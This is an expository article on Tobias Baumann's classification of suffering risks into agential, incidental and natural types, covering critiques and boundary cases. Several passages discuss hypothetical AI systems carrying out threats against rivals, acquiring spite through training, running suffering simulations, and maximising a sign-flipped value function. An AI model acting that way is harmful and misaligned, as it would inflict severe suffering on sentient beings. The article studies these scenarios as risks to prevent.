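# Tobias Baumann's classification of suffering risks: agential, incidental and natural

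## What suffering risks are and why Baumann classified them

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible futures that contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the research organisation Center for Reducing Suffering, divides them by how the suffering arises. In an agential s-risk someone causes it on purpose, in an incidental s-risk it is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and in a natural s-risk it occurs without any powerful agent causing it. The division comes from his short article *A typology of s-risks* (2018), which he revised in 2022. He also published a book on s-risks that year, *Avoiding the Worst*.

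### What counts as an s-risk

In the book, Baumann defines s-risks as scenarios that involve "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", which means the total must vastly exceed all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025) quotes this definition in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* and adds that a future with a great many fortunate lives still counts as an s-risk if it also contains vast severe suffering.

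Severity is how bad things are for one individual, and scale is how many individuals are in that state. Max Daniel, an early writer on s-risks, took these two dimensions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and explained them in a talk, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). A fatal car crash is severe but affects very few people. Lifelong torture is arguably more severe, but still affects only one. Daniel's main example came from the television series *Black Mirror*, where an operator breaks the will of a digital copy of a human mind by making her live through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel says explicitly that this is not an s-risk, because the suffering is severe but not large in scale.

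Other writers measure the scale differently. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), require the suffering to be significant relative to all the future suffering that one expects and could do something about. Under this definition, someone with a very grim forecast could not call a catastrophe an s-risk if it were small beside the rest of the suffering they expected, even if it exceeded all the suffering in Earth's history. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives both definitions. His book uses the one tied to Earth's past, which does not depend on a forecast.

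Existential risks are a different category from s-risks, though the two overlap. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Extinction is the most familiar example, but an empty universe would contain nobody who could suffer. Baumann's FAQ places uncontrolled AI in both categories. It also describes a civilisation that flourishes by its own standards while its computers run "suffering subroutines", processes similar enough to the pain-producing parts of a brain to involve suffering. This would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor also count as an s-risk a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, which is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

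Baumann concedes that the boundary between s-risks and existential risks depends partly on values. If the "potential" in the definition of existential risk means the potential for a future without severe suffering, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. Extinction and astronomical suffering are still different outcomes, however "potential" is defined.

Dystopias are easier to distinguish from suffering risks. According to Mat Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Baumann's reason is that a dystopian future need not involve astronomical suffering. Rozas cites the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which most readers would hate to see come about but whose citizens are mostly content.

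### Where such a scale could come from

No suffering on Earth today comes near the threshold, so the concept depends on two possible developments, space settlement and artificial sentience. Baumann (2017) points out that the observable universe has more stars than Earth has grains of sand, and a civilisation spread over even a small part of it could include an enormous number of sentient beings. Artificial sentience is the capacity of a digital or other artificial mind to have experiences. If such minds are possible, they may be cheap to make and profitable to use, and their owners could create them in greater numbers than any biological population would reach.

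Philosophers and scientists dispute whether artificial sentience is possible. Baumann argues that it probably is, though he says the debate is not settled. One of his arguments is a thought experiment in which computer chips replace the neurons of a living brain one by one, each doing the same job as the neuron it replaces. If the brain stops being sentient, it is hard to say which replacement ended its sentience. This gives some support to the possibility of artificial sentience, but someone who thinks living tissue matters can answer that sentience fades along the way.

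*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) attributes the uncertainty to a lack of consensus on what consciousness depends on. Surveys show the same division. In a survey reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that it will exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100. In another survey, mainly about infant consciousness, which Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers published in 2026, 6% of respondents counted some current AI systems as conscious and 39% some future ones. The figures are hard to compare because the first survey asked for probabilities and the second for a choice with no "don't know" option. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which discusses the second survey, argues against consciousness in ordinary present-day systems but concludes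 that a sufficiently different machine could have it.

If artificial sentience turned out to be impossible, the definition of an s-risk would still apply, but many of the scenarios it covers would be ruled out. Baumann's standard example of a scenario that would remain possible is the spread of wild animals to other planets, where they would suffer from hunger, parasites and predators.

### Factory farming and the threshold

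Writers on s-risks cite factory farming more than any other precedent. According to figures in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the number of land animals slaughtered for meat grew from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. In his 2017 introduction, Baumann calls factory farming "structurally similar" to an incidental s-risk. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, but people want cheap meat, technology makes it possible to produce it in miserable conditions, and not enough people care to stop it. He concludes that technical capacity and indifference are enough to cause a moral catastrophe.

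Yet factory farming is not an s-risk by Baumann's definition. In a footnote to the typology, he explains that the suffering in an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming is already severe enough, since Daniel, in his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope.

How much larger the suffering must be depends on the definition, because the footnote compares it with current suffering and the book compares it with all suffering on Earth so far. If "several" orders of magnitude means three, a future with a thousand times the present suffering could meet the footnote's definition in its first year. But animals have existed for more than half a billion years. If an average past year held about as much suffering as this one, that future would have to last about half a million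 years just to match the past total, and much longer to vastly exceed it. This is a rough estimate, and nobody knows when animals began to suffer.

In his review, Rozas's first of two objections to the definition is that its threshold is arbitrary and too restrictive. The chance that he might hurt his finger tomorrow is plainly not an s-risk, and suffering throughout the galaxy plainly is, but he sees no principled place to draw the line between them. He also dislikes that the definition doesn't count the rise of industrial animal farming as an s-risk that came true. He would rather speak of possible futures that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering".

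He is right that "astronomical" is arbitrary, but his replacement, "substantial", is no more precise. It would also make wars and famines count as s-risks, so the term would no longer pick out the unprecedented outcomes Baumann wanted to name. The narrower definition does not imply that factory farming is unimportant, since something can be urgent without being an s-risk.

Rozas's other objection is to how the definition adds up suffering across people. In Rozas's example, humanity settles the universe and everyone leads an amazing life, except that each person has a very mild unpleasant sensation for a few minutes. With enough people, those minutes add up to more than any threshold, so Rozas argues that Baumann must call this wonderful future a very serious s-risk.

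Rozas's example fails against the definition in the book. He paraphrases it as "astronomical amounts of total suffering on an unprecedented scale" and leaves out the word "severe". Nobody in his happy universe suffers severely, and adding up mild discomforts doesn't make any of them severe. But Baumann has often left the word out himself. The definition in the FAQ omits it, and the typology opens with "astronomical amounts of suffering". The objection works against those looser definitions, which is a good reason to keep the stricter one.

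A changed version of the example is harder to dismiss. The universe is still happy, but one person in ten billion lives in agony. That is severe suffering on an astronomical scale, so the future counts as an s-risk however good the other lives are. Knutsson accepts this result. Readers who believe that great happiness can outweigh suffering may accept it too, since they can agree that the agony is worth preventing and still prefer this future to none. But they will learn little from the label about whether the future is bad overall.

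Rozas mentions two alternatives to adding up suffering, and admits that they have unpalatable implications too. Measuring average well-being would almost entirely hide the one in ten billion. Counting the lives in which the bad outweighs the good would include them and exclude the universe of mild discomforts, but it would miss extreme suffering within lives that are good on the whole, which the word "severe" covers. Baumann's wording compares fairly well with these alternatives, although he doesn't specify how severe suffering has to be.

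### From the article to the book

Baumann's 2017 introduction names the incidental and agential types but not the natural type, which appears in the typology that the Center for Reducing Suffering published on 21 December 2018. *New book on s-risks* (Baumann, 2022) announced his book *Avoiding the Worst* in October 2022. Baumann said he wrote the book because no single comprehensive introduction to s-risks existed. He aimed it mainly at longtermist effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can and give great weight to the distant future. Its second chapter is called "Types of s-risks".

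The updated article and chapter 2 of the book appear to be nearly the same text. In a passage on simulated minds, the article refers to something "discussed in the previous chapter", which makes sense only in a book. Rozas's summary of the book also lists the same three types as the article, followed by the same further divisions: known and unknown s-risks, influenceable and non-influenceable ones, and s-risks that affect humans, nonhuman animals or artificial minds.

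An AI-generated abstract of Baumann's article, in an online bibliography that dates the article to 2018, lists a distinction between s-risks "by action and omission". The updated 2022 text lacks that distinction but includes the one about influence, which the abstract doesn't mention. This suggests that Baumann replaced one with the other and kept the three main types, though an automatic summary is weak evidence.

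### Why sort by mechanism

Baumann offers his classification as a way to work despite three difficulties in saying how an s-risk could come about. First, the distant future is hard to picture, just as a medieval scholar could not have anticipated the atomic bomb. Second, someone who tries to prevent a catastrophe centuries away never learns whether the attempt helped, unlike a doctor, who can see whether a treated patient recovers. Third, there is often no historical precedent.

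Baumann also worries that he and his readers will be misled by availability bias, the tendency to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is. If he described one s-risk in vivid detail, such as a sadistic dictator who controls a galaxy, people would start to think of s-risks in general that way. He suspects that the danger is spread over a broad range of sources, so he sketches many scenarios briefly and develops none at length. In his talk, Daniel warned that the same bias can also lead people to conclude too quickly that s-risks could never happen, because none has happened yet and so no example comes to mind.

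Sorting by mechanism suits this purpose better than listing scenarios, because a list can include only what somebody has already thought of. The category "suffering as a side effect of some other goal" also covers goals and technologies that nobody has yet imagined, and Baumann accordingly refers to unknown incidental, agential and natural s-risks. He does not claim that his classification is the only sensible one. He presents it as a basis for further research into which types contain the most expected suffering, which are neglected or easier to prevent, what makes them more likely or worse, and whether some measures would work against several types at once.

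The scenarios Baumann gives for each of the three types are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts. He calls them informed guesses and does not claim they are the most likely s-risks. He writes that all of them together might make up only a small fraction of the total, and that the rest might take forms as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was in the Middle Ages.

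## The three types: incidental, agential and natural

### Incidental s-risks

An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal creates a great deal of suffering that nobody is trying to cause. According to Baumann, the agents responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may prefer in theory to avoid it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices required. People who dislike how hens live but still buy the cheaper eggs have the second attitude.

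His wording leaves out agents who don't know that anyone is suffering. Daniel, in *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, a transcript of his 2017 talk, imagines artificial minds about as developed as nonhuman animals, which could suffer but couldn't tell anyone, so their makers might overlook it. Baumann raised the same worry in his 2017 introduction. He noted that many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise animal sentience for thousands of years, and that nobody yet has a reliable test for sentience in systems very different from a human brain. DiGiovanni's looser definition requires only that the agents were not trying to cause large amounts of suffering, so it also covers agents who don't know they are causing it.

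Baumann divides incidental s-risks by motive, starting with economic productivity. His precedent is factory farming, and DiGiovanni adds slavery. Slaveholders wanted labour, and DiGiovanni argues that, apart from corporal punishment, they did not generally intend the suffering but permitted it because they gave their victims so little moral consideration. In the scaled-up version, astronomical numbers of digital beings do the computing for an intergalactic civilisation, and technology such as AI has locked in the values that allow this.

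How likely this is depends largely on how hard it is to avoid. If engineers can easily design digital workers that suffer little or not at all, DiGiovanni considers the s-risk unlikely by default, since even slight concern would be enough to prevent it. If such designs are difficult, some agents may not bother with them. He says it is unclear how difficult they would be, though he reports an argument that digital minds can be designed for happiness more efficiently than biological ones.

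Baumann thinks suffering might be productive in training AI. In reinforcement learning, a training method for AI, the system receives a number called a reward after its actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Evolution gave animals pain as well as pleasure, which suggests to Baumann that learning may be more efficient when some rewards are negative. If he is right and sufficiently advanced learners can suffer, a company that wanted only the fastest training would produce suffering as a by-product.

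The inference from negative reward to suffering is doubtful. In a task with a fixed number of steps, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged. A system choosing between rewards of −1 and 0 faces the same decision as one choosing between 9 and 10, and it would be strange if only the first could be in pain. So if a learner suffers, the cause would have to be how it processes the signal, not the minus sign, and theories of consciousness differ on what kind of processing that might be.

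Agents may also cause suffering to gain knowledge, as they have in animal testing and in experiments on people who never consented. Future researchers could experiment on simulated minds instead, and DiGiovanni gives two reasons why they might create sentient ones. Many kinds of civilisation would want highly detailed simulations because these would make forecasts more accurate, and a simulation that reproduces a world faithfully enough might contain beings who feel what happens to them. For example, a civilisation might simulate the evolution of many forms of life to learn what aliens are likely to be like, so that it can avoid harmful encounters. Generations of simulated organisms would then go through the usual struggle for survival.

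Removing the suffering could be harder here than in digital labour, where workers can still do their jobs without feeling pain. A simulated animal that feels no pain may no longer be an accurate model of a real one. Even when the model would be accurate without the suffering, the researchers might leave it in to save time and effort.

An AI system could do the same without any human researcher. Baumann mentions one that simulates people to learn about human psychology or to predict other agents' behaviour. Bostrom uses the term "mindcrime" for harm to sentient simulations inside the thought processes of a superintelligent AI. Daniel illustrates it with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might simulate sentient beings to learn how to make more.

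*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats the labour and simulation scenarios and warns that simulations could create millions of suffering beings. That would be a moral disaster but far too small to be an s-risk, since even factory farming, with far more victims, falls short of the threshold. To reach an astronomical scale, the simulations would have to be enormous or continual. This seems more plausible for an AI that simulates its rivals to predict them than for a scientist running experiments, because the scientist often stops once an experiment has answered the question, while the AI might never have a reason to stop.

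Entertainment is the remaining motive on Baumann's list. Crowds once watched gladiator fights and public executions, and people today enjoy violent films and games. These films and games have no victims because their characters are fictional, but a game whose characters could feel would create victims every time someone played it. The suffering is incidental if players want the spectacle and would be just as happy with characters that feel nothing. Today's games already satisfy players with such characters, so developers would need a reason to use sentient ones, and the obvious candidate is greater realism.

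### Agential s-risks

In an agential s-risk, an agent actively and intentionally wants to cause harm. Hilton's *S-risks* (2022), a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists indifference to other groups among the causes of agential s-risks. Baumann's definitions suggest that harm from indifference is incidental instead, since a farmer who doesn't care about hens is not trying to hurt them.

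Sadism is the simplest motive. Baumann hopes that sadists will be rare and that social pressure and the law will restrain them. Daniel considers evil intent perhaps the least plausible route to an s-risk. But rarity offers less protection as technology improves. Sadists have so far needed physical access to victims or the help of a large organisation, whereas someone with enough computing power to create sentient minds might need neither.

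Hatred between groups can involve far more people. Humans readily divide the world into an ingroup and an outgroup, and Baumann writes that in extreme cases one side comes to want to harm the other as much as possible. He cites as precedents atrocities against people of the "wrong" religion, ethnic group or ideology. Of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts eight in which fanaticism was one of the main causes, among them the Second World War and the Taiping Rebellion. The essay defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means.

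The count is weaker evidence for agential s-risks than it first appears. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges that no single factor fully explains any atrocity, and names political and economic instability as another cause. Fanatics also kill people they have no particular wish to hurt. For example, most victims of Mao's Great Leap Forward died in a famine caused by a campaign to raise output, which looks more like incidental harm.

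Retribution is a desire to make others suffer for real or imagined wrongs. DiGiovanni notes that few humans want to increase suffering indiscriminately, but that people commonly feel that those who break basic moral or social rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. Baumann points to the extraordinarily cruel punishments in past and present penal systems. Because retributive feelings appear throughout history, DiGiovanni doubts they are a fluke and expects them to last unless people argue against them.

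A retributive ideology could also condemn almost everyone. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a group that may include anyone who does not share their beliefs. Social pressure is one of the safeguards against sadism, but it will not do much to restrain a torturer whose neighbours think the victims deserve it.

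These motives can strengthen one another in a war. Baumann argues that extreme conflict, besides making the combatants suffer, reinforces sadism, tribalism and the wish for revenge. It also gives each side a reason to threaten the worst outcome it can bring about, to make the other yield. Harm of this kind is instrumental, meaning that the agent uses it to get something else. As Daniel observes, countries rarely wage war because they value the bloodshed.

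DiGiovanni applies the point to AI systems with conflicting goals. If they fail to compromise, they may create outcomes that the other side hates, even though no system involved values those outcomes for their own sake. Everyone ends up worse off, so everyone had a reason to avoid this, but DiGiovanni argues that the known causes of war between rational humans would apply to AI systems too. For example, one system might commit itself to carrying out a threat, to make the threat believable, when the other has already committed itself never to give in. The threat is then carried out even though neither wanted that, because both have ruled out the choices that would have prevented it.

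An AI might also acquire a desire to harm others for its own sake. DiGiovanni suggests that training could select for spite or vengefulness, as evolution did in humans, or that a system trained on human data could imitate vengeful people. His example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023. The example shows how easily systems pick up vengeful language, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with power, because a chatbot can produce vengeful sentences without having any lasting goal of revenge.

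### Malevolent people in power

The same motives become more dangerous in a ruler. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use "malevolent" for people with clearly elevated levels of at least some of four traits, known to psychologists as the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's importance and an excessive need for admiration
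- Psychopathy: callousness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt
- Sadism: taking pleasure in the pain of others

Mild forms are common, and most people who enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment are not dangerous. But the traits tend to occur together, so, as DiGiovanni points out, people who want others to suffer may also be unusually good at manipulation and keen on power. Althaus and Baumann cite studies suggesting that malevolent people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

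Their main historical cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered that their loved ones watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had a film made of the agonising executions of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he had it shown again and again. This cruelty matters for the classification because it went well beyond what these men needed to stay in power.

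Such leaders could aggravate agential s-risks. Althaus and Baumann expect them to be more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, so their conflicts would be more likely to escalate. AI systems might inherit these tendencies from them. Malevolent people also tend to take more risks, and one in charge of an advanced AI project might ignore warning signs and lose control of the system. The AI could then cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, so malevolence is also a risk factor for incidental s-risks.

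Althaus and Baumann's most extreme scenario is a dictatorship that never ends. Death has so far limited every tyrant's rule. They ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had possessed an obedient, highly capable AI and the technology to upload his mind to a computer, which would have made him effectively immortal. Such a ruler might gain control of Earth and eventually of the observable universe, with nobody left to restrain his sadism.

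Malevolent dictators presided over some of the worst atrocities, but Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that instability and extremist ideology may explain these better than personality does. Historians may also look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Against this, Althaus and Baumann mention leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who rose within fairly autocratic systems, seemed more benevolent and adopted relatively beneficial policies. But hindsight could just as easily distort how historians see these men. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent rulers worsen broad dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak". The dictatorship scenario depends less on historical evidence, because a sadist whom nobody could remove or outlive would be dangerous whatever caused past wars and atrocities.

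### Natural s-risks

A natural s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale that no powerful agent causes. Baumann's model is the suffering of wild animals, which make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* summarises a paper that attributes much of their suffering to high reproductive rates, scarce resources and antagonism between species.

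Reproductive rates explain why the numbers are so large. In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that survive to reproduce. If a pair of fish produces 10,000 young over a lifetime, the other 9,998 die before reproducing, many from starvation or predation. How much they suffer depends on whether animals so young can feel anything.

Wild animal suffering would be a natural s-risk if it were common on many planets, or if it eventually spread through the cosmos on its own. If humans spread it, for instance by making other planets habitable, Baumann would call the s-risk incidental. He admits that "risk" may be the wrong word for suffering that is already happening elsewhere. He keeps the word for simplicity, using it to mean the risk that people will fail to do what they could to reduce such suffering.

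Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other types. Nobody has observed alien life, so the evidence does not suggest that anything like wild animal suffering is common in the universe. He also sees little reason to expect a new natural source of astronomical suffering.

DiGiovanni replies that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens does not imply that there are no sentient ones. The Milky Way may contain billions of planets that could sustain life, and animals without technology would send no signals. Humans have used radio for little more than a century, so someone listening for signals from Earth at a random moment since animals first appeared would have had roughly a one in five million chance of hearing any.

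Still, the absence of visible alien civilisations is some evidence against a universe full of animals because, as DiGiovanni concedes in a footnote, intelligent civilisations would be more common where sentient life is more common. The strength of this evidence depends on how often animal life gives rise to a civilisation that lasts long enough for others to notice it, which nobody knows.

DiGiovanni weakens Baumann's argument from the lack of observed life, but natural s-risks could still rank low. His reply gives no reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. A civilisation that settled space could also create minds that vastly outnumber the animals on Earth-like planets, which would make the worst incidental and agential outcomes larger than the natural ones.

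Future agents might also choose not to help. DiGiovanni writes that they might not care about animals on other planets, or might put other goals first, including leaving nature undisturbed. They might also fear that intervening would make things worse, though he expects better forecasting to reduce that fear. People could become more concerned once they had the power to help, or they could go on thinking that suffering they did not cause is not their responsibility. To help, they would have to travel into space, which would also give them the means to cause suffering there.

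### Divisions that cut across the types

Baumann's other divisions, such as the one between known and unknown s-risks, apply to all three types. Known s-risks are scenarios that people can already conceive of, while unknown ones are those that nobody has thought of and perhaps nobody could understand. An unknown incidental s-risk would come from an unanticipated mechanism, and an unknown agential one from an unanticipated reason to cause harm. An unknown natural s-risk would come to light if new discoveries showed that the universe already contains astronomical suffering.

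Baumann also separates s-risks by whether they affect humans, nonhuman animals or artificial minds. His examples mostly concern animals and artificial minds, because he thinks people are more likely to neglect them. Finally, he calls an s-risk influenceable if someone could in principle do something to prevent it, however difficult in practice, and he recommends ignoring s-risks that are not influenceable.

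Suppose a company plans to run digital workers on computers around thousands of stars, and training the workers will make them suffer. This is a known, incidental s-risk that affects artificial minds. It is also influenceable, because a law could forbid the training before the company expands. If the company's owners instead torture the workers in revenge for a strike, the s-risk becomes agential, but the other labels stay the same. If the workers are uploaded copies of humans, it is less clear whether they count as humans or as artificial minds.

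If the company belonged to an alien civilisation in a galaxy so distant that the expansion of the universe puts it permanently out of reach, the suffering would still be incidental, but nobody here could influence it in any ordinary way. Nor could we influence the suffering of wild animals in that galaxy, which would be natural. Baumann notes in a footnote that, according to some decision theories, people may be able to affect regions they cannot physically reach if their decisions are correlated with decisions made there. On such a theory, we might be able to influence what happens to the alien company's workers if its owners reason enough like us.

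## Cases that test the boundaries between the types

Taken together, Baumann's separate definitions of the three types imply that an s-risk is natural if no powerful agent brings the suffering about, agential if one does so intending harm, and incidental if one does so without intending harm. Baumann comments on only a few of the hard cases, so readers have to apply his definitions to the others themselves.

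The word "powerful" in Baumann's phrase "a powerful agent" excludes predators. A wolf hurts the deer it eats, perhaps on purpose, but Baumann lists predation among the harms of nature. The word fits markets less well. One shopper who buys eggs has almost no power over how hens live, and the suffering results from millions of such purchases. Baumann treats factory farming as the model for incidental s-risks, so "a powerful agent" has to include people who are powerful only as a group.

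"Agential risk" has another meaning in writing on extinction. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) uses it for the danger that agents willing to destroy the world will get the technology to do so.

### Wildlife on other planets

DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation from Earth that spreads wildlife through space, either by terraforming planets (making them habitable) or by directed panspermia (deliberately sending out simple organisms from which animals might evolve). If nobody protected the animals, each planet would eventually contain, on average, about as much suffering as Earth has in its entire evolutionary history, so a thousand such planets would contain about a thousand times as much.

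Baumann and DiGiovanni both class this as an incidental s-risk, though the animals' lives would be no different from those in a natural s-risk. Suppose an asteroid strike knocks a rock off Earth and the rock carries microbes to a lifeless planet, or a space probe carries the same microbes there. A billion years later, the animals there starve and eat one another in the same way in both cases, but their suffering is natural if the rock brought the microbes and incidental if the probe did.

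This is reasonable for a classification of causes, because different decisions would prevent the two outcomes. A civilisation can prevent the probe's version by not launching the probe, whereas someone has to find the planet and intervene to prevent the rock's version.

DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to create biological life in the distant future may be fairly weak. But some agents, like many people now, might value undisturbed nature for its own sake. They wouldn't accept digital minds as a substitute, and they might consider the spread of natural life worth the extra suffering. They would accept the suffering without wanting it, which fits Baumann's description of an incidental s-risk.

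A harder case to classify is a probe whose builders sterilised it badly and never knew it carried microbes. They were neither indifferent to the suffering nor unwilling to give up what was needed to avoid it, so Baumann's wording doesn't cover them. The s-risk is still incidental under the two questions, since the builders caused it without intending it. This holds even if they died out long before the first animal evolved, provided that the causation question concerns who started the process rather than who is around when the suffering occurs.

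### Suffering that a civilisation could relieve

Suppose a civilisation discovers a galaxy full of suffering animals, has the means to help them and does nothing. Baumann would call this a natural s-risk. But in his footnote on the word "risk", he defines the danger as our failing to do what we could, which involves an agent in the one type that is supposed to have none. DiGiovanni similarly explains natural s-risks mainly by agents' reasons for not intervening: indifference, other priorities and fear of making things worse.

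A civilisation might leave wild animals to suffer because it is indifferent, has other priorities, or fears making things worse. The first two reasons closely match the two attitudes in Baumann's definition of an incidental s-risk. A civilisation that ignores the animals because it doesn't care about them has the same attitude as an indifferent factory farmer, and the only difference is that it didn't start the suffering. The third reason matches neither attitude; a civilisation that sincerely expects vaccines or contraception to backfire isn't sacrificing the animals to some other goal.

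One argument for giving omission its own category is that many people consider causing harm worse than letting it happen. Unruh defends a version of this view in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, arguing that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. A separate category would also distinguish neglect from suffering that nobody could have relieved. The summary of Baumann's 2018 version suggests that he once separated s-risks by action from s-risks by omission.

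But omission isn't confined to natural suffering. A civilisation could also stand by while its neighbours exploit digital workers, or while a dictator tortures his subjects. DiGiovanni writes that no s-risk can occur unless the agents with most of the power in the long-term future lack sufficient motivation to prevent it or to avoid causing it. This is slightly too strong, since they might care a great deal and still fail. If he is even roughly right, though, almost every s-risk involves an omission, and a fourth type called "omission" would overlap almost completely with the other three.

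Omission therefore works better as a further question to ask about every type, which is whether anyone could have stopped it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg take a similar approach to extinction risks in a 2020 paper that Korhonen discusses in *On extinction risk, commons risk, and “natural” disasters*. They classify each risk by asking three questions, including how it starts to cause damage. An asteroid is a natural risk by that measure, whatever people later fail to do about it. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that concentrating on hazards, the discrete causes of a catastrophe, is too narrow because weaknesses in a society also contribute. In the suffering galaxy, the animals' natural conditions would be the hazard and the civilisation's indifference would be the weakness.

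Some omissions would still be hard to classify. A sadistic ruler who finds the galaxy might leave the animals alone because he enjoys their suffering. His motive is agential, but he didn't cause the suffering, so the s-risk is natural. If he sends warships to turn back rescuers, he arguably becomes a cause of all the suffering they would have ended, and the s-risk becomes agential. A civilisation that launched microbes long ago and could still recall the probes also falls between acting and failing to act. Unruh lists cases in which people let themselves do harm as a problem for the distinction between doing and allowing.

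### Threats from agents who do not value suffering

Suppose an AI threatens to create a vast number of suffering minds unless a rival gives up its territory. The rival refuses, and the AI carries out the threat. The AI didn't value suffering and would have preferred the territory, but it caused the suffering on purpose, so Baumann discusses threats under agential s-risks.

In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel instead divided s-risks into those that arise by accident, through evil intent and through conflict. In an accident nobody intends the harm, with evil intent someone wants it for its own sake, and in a conflict someone uses it strategically. His example of conflict is the operator in *Black Mirror*, who wants the digital woman to obey and doesn't value her suffering in itself.

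Baumann's agential type covers suffering caused with either evil or strategic intent. Grouping the two makes sense because an agent that causes suffering deliberately has a reason to make it severe. Someone making a threat looks for the outcome that the other side most wants to avoid, which could be as bad as anything a sadist would choose. By contrast, a company gains nothing by making its digital workers suffer more than the work requires.

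One way to test for intention is to ask whether the agent's plan would fail if the victims turned out to feel nothing. The company's plan would still work, but the sadist's would fail, and so would the threat if the rival found out. This test also clears up a confusing phrase in Baumann's article, which describes some incidental suffering as "instrumental for information gain". A researcher who simulates people to study their voting habits would get the same data if the simulations felt nothing, so any suffering is incidental. But if the research is about pain itself, the experiment works only if the victims suffer. Baumann doesn't discuss that case, but by this test the harm is agential, even if the researcher hates causing it.

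The main disadvantage of combining the two kinds of intent is that it hides a difference in likelihood, since Daniel considers conflict a more plausible source of s-risks than evil intent. Readers told only that agential s-risks come from agents who want to cause harm might conclude that these risks are about as rare as sadists. The remedies also differ, because a sadist wants the suffering itself, while an agent that makes threats may accept a deal that gives it some of what it wants.

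A war can also include suffering that nobody intends. An army may want enemy soldiers out of the fight without wanting them to be in pain. Baumann nevertheless counts combatants' suffering as one reason why large-scale warfare might be an agential s-risk. If we judge intent separately for each harm, some of that suffering is incidental.

### Indifference

Baumann lists indifference under incidental s-risks, but Hilton's profile for 80,000 Hours lists it under agential ones, including indifference to other species and other forms of sentient life. The profile also gives factory farming as an example of an incidental process. Because factory farming depends on indifference to other species, it fits the profile's descriptions of both types.

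If indifference were enough to make harm agential, most of Baumann's incidental scenarios would become agential. A company that didn't care about its digital workers would cause an agential s-risk, as would a scientist who ignored the suffering of simulated people. The incidental type would include only cases where agents regretted the suffering but wouldn't make sacrifices to prevent it, and perhaps cases where they didn't know about it. Two companies could cause identical suffering to identical workers, but their s-risks would be of different types if only one company's directors regretted it.

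Hilton may have meant, more defensibly, that indifference can explain why an agent is willing to harm others on purpose. An AI that feels nothing for simulated bystanders might torture millions of them to put pressure on a rival that cares about them. The s-risk would be agential because the plan requires their suffering. If the same AI, just as indifferent, used the bystanders for labour and they suffered as a side effect, the s-risk would be incidental. Baumann's placement is better because it distinguishes these two cases.

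### Near misses

A near miss occurs when an AI trained to care about suffering increases it because its goal is slightly wrong. DiGiovanni points out that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so an AI that acquired one of them by mistake would be unlikely to try to increase suffering. When training almost succeeds, suffering strongly influences the AI's decisions, and a small error might then lead the AI to seek suffering instead of avoiding it.

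SignFlip is one of two examples Brian Tomasik gives in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. An AI contains a function V that perfectly represents human values, assigning higher numbers to better futures. Its designers tell it to maximise V, but an error reverses the sign and it maximises −V, so it seeks the worst possible future by human standards. Tomasik calls this a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic, and notes that error-correcting memory and independent checks would reduce the danger.

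In his other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The error is a slightly wrong definition of a happy mind rather than a reversed sign, and many of the minds the AI creates may suffer from severe depression, anxiety or other mental illnesses.

In SignFlip, a near miss, the AI aims to cause suffering although its designers wanted the opposite. The s-risk is a terrible accident, and therefore incidental, if the designers' intention determines the type, but agential if the AI's does. Baumann's article doesn't mention near misses, but its definition of agential s-risks requires only that "an agent" intentionally wants to cause harm, as the AI does here. DiGiovanni also lists near misses under agential s-risks.

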